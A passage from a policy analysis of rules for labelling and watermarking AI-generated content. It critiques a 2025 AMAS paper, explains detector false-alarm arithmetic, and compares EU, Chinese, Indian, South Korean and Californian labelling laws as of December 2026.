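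A regulator could save a lot of work by starting from C2PA's programme. But C2PA also writes the specification, and some applicants are C2PA members, so a government might want an independent body to repeat part of the evaluation. The programme also concentrates on products that create and read records, and a certified camera is not much help if the record is lost when someone posts the picture.

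Social platforms often seem to fail to tell users that content is AI-generated. In October 2025 the Washington Post uploaded a video made with Sora, OpenAI's video generator, to eight platforms. The file carried Content Credentials, but only YouTube told viewers that the video was not real, and they had to open the description to find out. One video can't establish a failure rate, but Indicator, a publication about online deception, ran a larger audit that autumn and found that platforms correctly labelled only about 30% of its 516 test posts.

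Both tests looked at what users see, so a missing label could mean either that the platform deleted the record or that it kept the record but did not display it. Certification testers should download the file again and check whether it still contains the record. Governments would then know whether to require platforms to preserve records or to display them.

### Why a scheme needs numbers

The paper's watermarking checklist is a reasonable guide to buying a product. Buyers first consider content types, cost, licences and ease of use. They then check how well each shortlisted watermark resists forgery, whether people can notice it, and how often software detects it after someone modifies the content. But the checklist doesn't specify which modifications to test or what detection rate is good enough, so two companies could both report completing it even if one had a detection rate of 99% and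 the other 40%.

A table after the checklist lists eleven suppliers whose products Buttle and Parokkil say they checked. They give no test results and state that they are not recommending any of the suppliers, so an official should not treat the table as a list of approved products. Only the entry for Google DeepMind's SynthID mentions AI-generated content, while several others are about protecting films, sports broadcasts or confidential documents.

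A single percentage isn't enough for a pass mark either. Suppose a detector catches 95% of AI-made items and wrongly flags 1% of real ones, a much lower rate of false alarms than in the earlier campaign example. An authority runs it on 10,000 items:

| | 500 items are AI-made | 100 items are AI-made |
|---|---|---|
| AI-made items flagged | 475 | 95 |
| Real items flagged | 95 | 99 |
| Share of flags that are right | 83% | 49% |

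The detector is equally good in both cases, but its flags are less reliable in the second because there are fewer AI-made items to find and more real ones to flag by mistake. A supplier could truthfully advertise the 83% from a test set with many fakes, and a regulator who bought the product could then find that half of its flags were wrong.

Overall accuracy is even more misleading. If 100 of the 10,000 items are AI-made, a program that never flags anything is right 99% of the time.

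A scheme therefore needs separate limits for missed fakes and false alarms, and the limits should depend on what happens after a flag. If a human reviews each flagged recording, it may be acceptable for only 49% of flags to be right. If flagged recordings are removed automatically, the authority might want at least 90% of flags to be right. With 100 fakes among 10,000 items and the same 95% detection rate, the detector could meet that target only if it wrongly flagged no more than about one in 1,000 real items.

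To be 95% confident that a detector's false-alarm rate is below one in 1,000, a laboratory would have to test it on about 3,000 genuine recordings without a single false alarm. The recordings should also resemble those the authority will receive, including speech in minority languages, calls on bad phone lines and compressed voice messages, because a detector that passes on clean studio speech could still fail on these.

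A usable requirement for watermarks might be that software detects the mark in at least 95% of watermarked recordings after they have been compressed and sent over a phone call, and wrongly reports one in no more than one in 1,000 recordings that never had it. These figures are illustrative, and a regulator would have to set its own after trials. The closest things to a test method in the paper's lists are an MPEG-21 technical report from 2004 and IEEE P3361, a draft on measuring watermark robustness.

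## How the advice compares with national labelling rules

Officials who find the paper's advice too general can look at what other governments have done. Buttle and Parokkil provide a survey of laws and a timeline, but the survey and timeline need checking against the official texts.

### The paper's survey of laws

The entry on the EU AI Act is the most detailed. Buttle and Parokkil describe Article 50(2) as a duty on providers of "general-purpose AI tools" to tag AI-generated content. The duty actually covers any AI system that generates synthetic audio, images, video or text, so a small company that sells only a voice cloner must also comply. The survey also leaves out Article 50(4), under which anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake must disclose it. That provision matters more for campaign audio, because it applies to the party that uses the audio. The survey correctly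 treats the Act as existing law, whereas a later passage calls it "proposed".

The policy paper also lists the Council of Europe's convention on AI under the EU heading, although the Council is not part of the EU. It credits the convention with recommendations on fact-checking and platform design that come from a different Council of Europe document, a 2023 guidance note on disinformation.

For China, the survey covers the 2023 deep synthesis provisions, which require labels on AI-generated content and, according to IAPP's *Artificial illusion*, identity checks on users and embedded watermarks. It omits the much more detailed labelling measures and the mandatory technical standard that four Chinese agencies issued in March 2025, four months before the paper came out. The omission is surprising because CAICT, an AMAS member, is a research institute under one of those agencies, the industry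 ministry.

The policy paper omits South Korea's AI Basic Act, which became law in January 2025, and the Take It Down Act, a US federal law of May 2025 against publishing intimate images, including deepfakes, without consent.

The timeline of "ethical and legal frameworks" has three American entries from 2023 and 2024. None was in force in July 2025:

- **AB 3211**, a California bill on provenance data, passed the state Assembly in 2024, but the Senate never voted on it and it died at the end of the session.
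- **The COPIED Act**, a US Senate bill on provenance standards, expired with the old Congress in January 2025. Its sponsors reintroduced it that April, so it was a pending bill.
- **President Biden's executive order on AI** took effect in October 2023. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025.

California's governor signed a labelling law, SB 942, in September 2024. The 2025 paper's timeline omits this law, though it includes a California bill that never became law.

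A later AMAS project has a better design. According to Sala, in *From deepfakes to digital trust*, young researchers in the collaboration have built an interactive map that colours each jurisdiction by status: enacted and enforced, draft, voluntary standard or regulatory gap. These categories would make it clear that AB 3211 is not a law.

### The rules in December 2026

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act began to apply on 2 August 2026. Providers must mark their systems' output in a machine-readable form, and professional users must disclose deepfakes and AI-generated text on matters of public interest. The Digital Omnibus, which amended the Act in July, gave providers of systems already on the market until 2 December to start marking output, according to the law firm Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). The delay did not cover the other transparency duties,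 according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. A professional user who published a cloned voice in September therefore had to disclose it, even if the tool did not yet have to add a mark.

Nobody has to mark content that was already in circulation before 2 August, though the Commission recommends doing so where technically feasible, according to COBALT's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

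A voluntary code, announced on 10 June in the European Commission's *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), provides the practical detail. Independent experts drafted it, and the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, assessed it as adequate. Companies that sign must still obey the Act, but enforcement will focus on whether they follow the code, according to the Commission's *Benefits of becoming a signatory of the Code of Practice* (2026). Article 50 exempts AI-generated text that a person has reviewed and for which someone holds editorial responsibility. Media companies that sign may rely on their existing editorial procedures to meet these conditions, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

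China's labelling measures have applied since 1 September 2025. AI services must add a visible or audible label to content that could mislead the public, and a hidden record to the file's metadata. The standard GB 45438-2025 specifies how. On a video, for example, the label must appear at the start for at least two seconds, in letters no smaller than 5% of the picture's shortest side. Audio can have a spoken notice or beeps that spell "AI" in Morse code.

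Platforms must check uploads and attach one of three notices. If the metadata identifies the content as AI-generated, the platform tells viewers that it is. If that metadata is missing but the uploader declares the use of AI, the platform says the content may be AI-generated. If there is neither metadata nor a declaration, but the platform finds signs of AI, it labels the content as suspected AI-generated. This is a sensible way to handle unreliable detectors, because viewers can see how strong the evidence is.

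India amended its IT Rules in February 2026. Tools that create realistic synthetic audio or video must label it prominently and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier. Large social platforms must ask users whether an upload is synthetic and use technical measures to check the answer. An earlier draft required labels to cover at least 10% of the picture, but the government dropped this requirement. Routine editing in good faith is exempt, which would cover removing wind noise from a speech.

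South Korea's AI Basic Act applies to businesses that develop AI or offer products and services that use it. They must label generative AI output, and if the content is hard to tell from reality, people must be able to recognise the label. For other output, a machine-readable mark is enough if the business also tells the user at least once.

California's SB 942 applies to AI providers with more than a million monthly users. They must put a hidden disclosure in images, video and audio, give users the option of a visible one, and offer a free tool that detects the provider's own content. AB 853, signed in October 2025, postponed these duties by seven months and added new ones. From 2027, large platforms must show users the provenance data they find and must not knowingly strip it. From 2028, makers of new cameras and phones must let users embed such data.

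| | EU | China | India | South Korea | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must act | AI providers; professional users | AI services, platforms, app stores, users | AI tools, platforms, users of large platforms | Businesses that develop or offer AI | Large AI providers; later platforms and device makers |
| Visible or audible label | Deepfakes and some text | Yes, where content could mislead | Yes | Yes, for realistic content | At the user's option |
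| Hidden mark | Yes | Yes | Yes, where feasible | Permitted alternative for other content | Yes |
| Standard named | None | GB 45438-2025 | None | None | None |
| Who checks | National authorities and the EU's AI Office | Internet, telecoms, police and broadcasting authorities | Platforms, then government and courts | Science and ICT ministry | Attorney general and local government lawyers |
| Penalty | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover | Set by other laws | Loss of immunity for users' posts | Up to 30 million won | $5,000 per violation per day |
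| Start date | 2 August 2026; 2 December for marks from older systems | 1 September 2025 | 20 February 2026 | 22 January 2026; no fines for at least a year | 2 August 2026; platforms 2027; devices 2028 |

The EU's maximum fine, the higher of the two amounts according to FEDIL's *AI Act update*, is far larger than South Korea's, which is worth roughly $20,000. A large company could treat the Korean fine as a minor expense. The potential cost in India is harder to estimate because a platform that loses its immunity can be liable for what its users post.

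These differences also matter for the election authority's rule on campaign audio. A party that clones its candidate's voice must disclose this under the EU Act, and in China and India it would have to declare the recording when uploading it to a large platform. South Korea's AI Basic Act and California's SB 942 put no such duty on the party, since it only uses the tool, so an authority that copied only one of these laws would not cover the party. Both places have separate laws for campaigns. South Korea bans campaign deepfakes in the 90 days before a vote, and California requires political committees to disclose AI in their advertisements.

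### International standards and independent checks

None of the five laws names an ISO, IEC or ITU standard for marking content, though China's names a national one. The EU requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, taking into account the state of the art "as may be reflected in relevant technical standards". This allows the use of international standards but does not require it. India and South Korea specify the result they want and let companies choose the format.

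California comes closest to the paper's advice. AB 853 refers platforms to widely adopted specifications from "an established standards-setting body", a term that very probably covers C2PA. But C2PA is an industry coalition, so even in California, platforms are likely to use a standard from outside the three organisations behind the paper.

The EU code also supports shared formats more than the Act itself does. The March draft promoted open standards and a common EU icon for labels, according to Simmons & Simmons' *AI View* (2026). The final text contains a useful commitment on provenance, which IPTC, the press industry's metadata body, quotes in *EU AI Transparency Code of Practice June 2026* (2026). When signatories' AI systems transform existing content, the signatories will "retain, and abstain from intentionally altering or removing, existing metadata markings" that open standards make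 recognisable. In IPTC's own interpretation, another passage encourages adding CAWG metadata to C2PA records. The commitment doesn't help when a social platform strips the record from an ordinary upload, a problem that California's rule for platforms addresses.

No law in the table cites the 2025 paper, and governments had adopted four of the five before it appeared, so any similarity between these rules and the paper's advice is not evidence that the paper influenced them.

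The laws differ more from the paper's advice on conformity assessment. None requires an independent body to test or certify marks before companies use them. In China, the state checks the material on labelling that AI services must submit when they register algorithms or undergo security assessments. South Korea's Act provides government support for voluntary AI certification. In California, the public can use the provider's detection tool, but the provider also makes the mark. If the watermark doesn't survive a phone call, the tool may report only that it found nothing.

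The lack of required testing is a weakness. The EU, for instance, requires marks to be robust but does not require a laboratory to measure how many survive compression. Regulators can investigate afterwards, but they will need a test method to prove that a mark was too weak. However, compulsory certification would have been difficult to introduce in 2026 without agreed tests, and it could have kept small companies out of the market. The paper's milder suggestion that governments "consider" a certification scheme seems about right for now, provided that they start developing the tests.

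### Could one marked file satisfy several laws?

Suppose a company uses AI to make a video of a flooded street and wants to publish it in all five places. It could prepare the file in this order:

1. Add a visible label that meets the Chinese rules on wording, size and duration, with a translation for each audience.
2. Embed a watermark.
3. Fill in China's metadata field, which contains codes for the service and the piece of content.
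4. Sign a Content Credentials record with the provider's name, the system and version, the time and a unique identifier. These are the details California requires, and the identifier would also help in India.

The company has to add the Chinese field before signing, because the hash in the Content Credentials record covers the rest of the file. Adding the field later would make the check fail.

Chinese platforms must add their own name or code and a content number to the metadata of AI-generated uploads. That changes the file, so its original Content Credentials would no longer verify unless the platform signed a new record that refers to the old one. The Chinese standard doesn't require such a record. It includes optional fields in which a company can store information to protect the label's integrity.

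One file could therefore contain the marks that several laws require, at least when it leaves the company. Marking the file would not meet other duties, such as offering a detection tool in California or declaring the upload in India. It is also unknown whether regulators would accept the same watermark as robust enough, because most of the laws set no threshold for robustness.

AMAS's young researchers want to go further with a "compliance passport", a machine-readable record built on C2PA that would accompany content across borders. Sala describes this as still a goal. A platform could use the passport to identify which rules apply to a file, but it would need to remain usable even when platforms alter or delete metadata, and a regulator would still have to accept it.

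### The July 2026 policy paper

AMAS's second policy paper covers the law on generative AI in different regions, the subject on which the 2025 paper was weakest. In a post for ITU, Sala writes that the second paper gives a clearer picture of how governments are responding and "where legal and policy approaches are beginning to converge". The post does not list the points of convergence or mention corrections to the earlier survey.

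All five laws in the table put duties on the companies that supply the AI and accept machine-readable marks, although South Korea does not always require one. The laws differ most on whether ordinary viewers must see a label and whether platforms have to look for marks. A government drafting a new law could follow all five in putting duties on AI suppliers, but it would have to choose between competing approaches to platforms.

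Sala's post also calls for making media literacy "a formal cornerstone of AI and deepfake legislation". Sala argues that people who can judge content for themselves reduce the need for takedowns, which protects free expression. The post does not attribute this call to the new paper, so it is best cited as the chair's view. It goes beyond the 2025 paper, which includes public education as one row of the PDR table but not among its seven recommendations to policymakers.

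That is a good reason to fund media literacy, but less clearly a reason to put it in a deepfake law. Parliament could require an election authority to run a campaign before each vote. An auditor could check that the campaign ran, but it would be much harder to establish whether voters became better at spotting fakes. One of the young researchers' projects, STOP&SCAN, teaches people to pause, assess a message's source, content and alignment, and reflect before acting. Sala reports that the project draws on psychological research, but she gives no trial results. Companies might also use such a requirement to shift responsibility to the public. Sala presents literacy as a complement to labels, watermarks and provenance tools, and a law should treat it the same way.

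### National or international standards

Buttle and Parokkil warn that separate national requirements fragment the market, and the flood video example supports this. The company has to write two metadata records for one file, and if ten more countries followed China's example, it might need twelve. Large companies can manage this, but a small developer might leave some countries out. A national format can also lock domestic companies into technology that nobody else uses.

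The case for national standards is stronger than the paper suggests. A government can make its own standard binding and decide when it takes effect. China published its standard at the end of February 2025 and enforced it from 1 September, so companies had six months to prepare for a precise set of requirements. ISO's standard for Content Credentials was still unfinished at the time. The TBT Agreement doesn't oblige a government to wait years for an international standard, because it requires governments to use such standards only where they exist or are about to be completed.

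The EU's more open approach gave companies less time to work with the details. The Commission published the final code 53 days before Article 50 began to apply, and COBALT dates the official guidelines to 20 July, 13 days before that date. Companies had known about the general duty for two years, but those that waited for the details before designing a watermark had very little time.

Speed and precision don't make a national standard good. If the mark it requires is weak, making the standard binding spreads the weak mark faster. A country's market power also matters. China's market is large enough for foreign companies to build a special version for it, but they might ignore a format invented by a country of five million people.

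Partnership on AI's *Advancing Transparency of AI-Generated Media in the EU Code of Practice* calls for investment in standards work at C2PA and the US agency NIST alongside regulation in different countries. The organisation, a non-profit whose partners include AI companies and civil society groups, also points out that the EU code is voluntary and that Meta had declined to join a similar effort, which matters because an open standard does not help much if the largest platforms can ignore it.

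A country can also adopt an international standard as its national one, as Japan did with the medical device standard. A government could do this with the published part of JPEG Trust, make it binding for the products it suits, and accept other formats that pass the same tests. This would give a shared format the force of national law. A rule that cites C2PA's specification for now should set a date for reviewing that choice.
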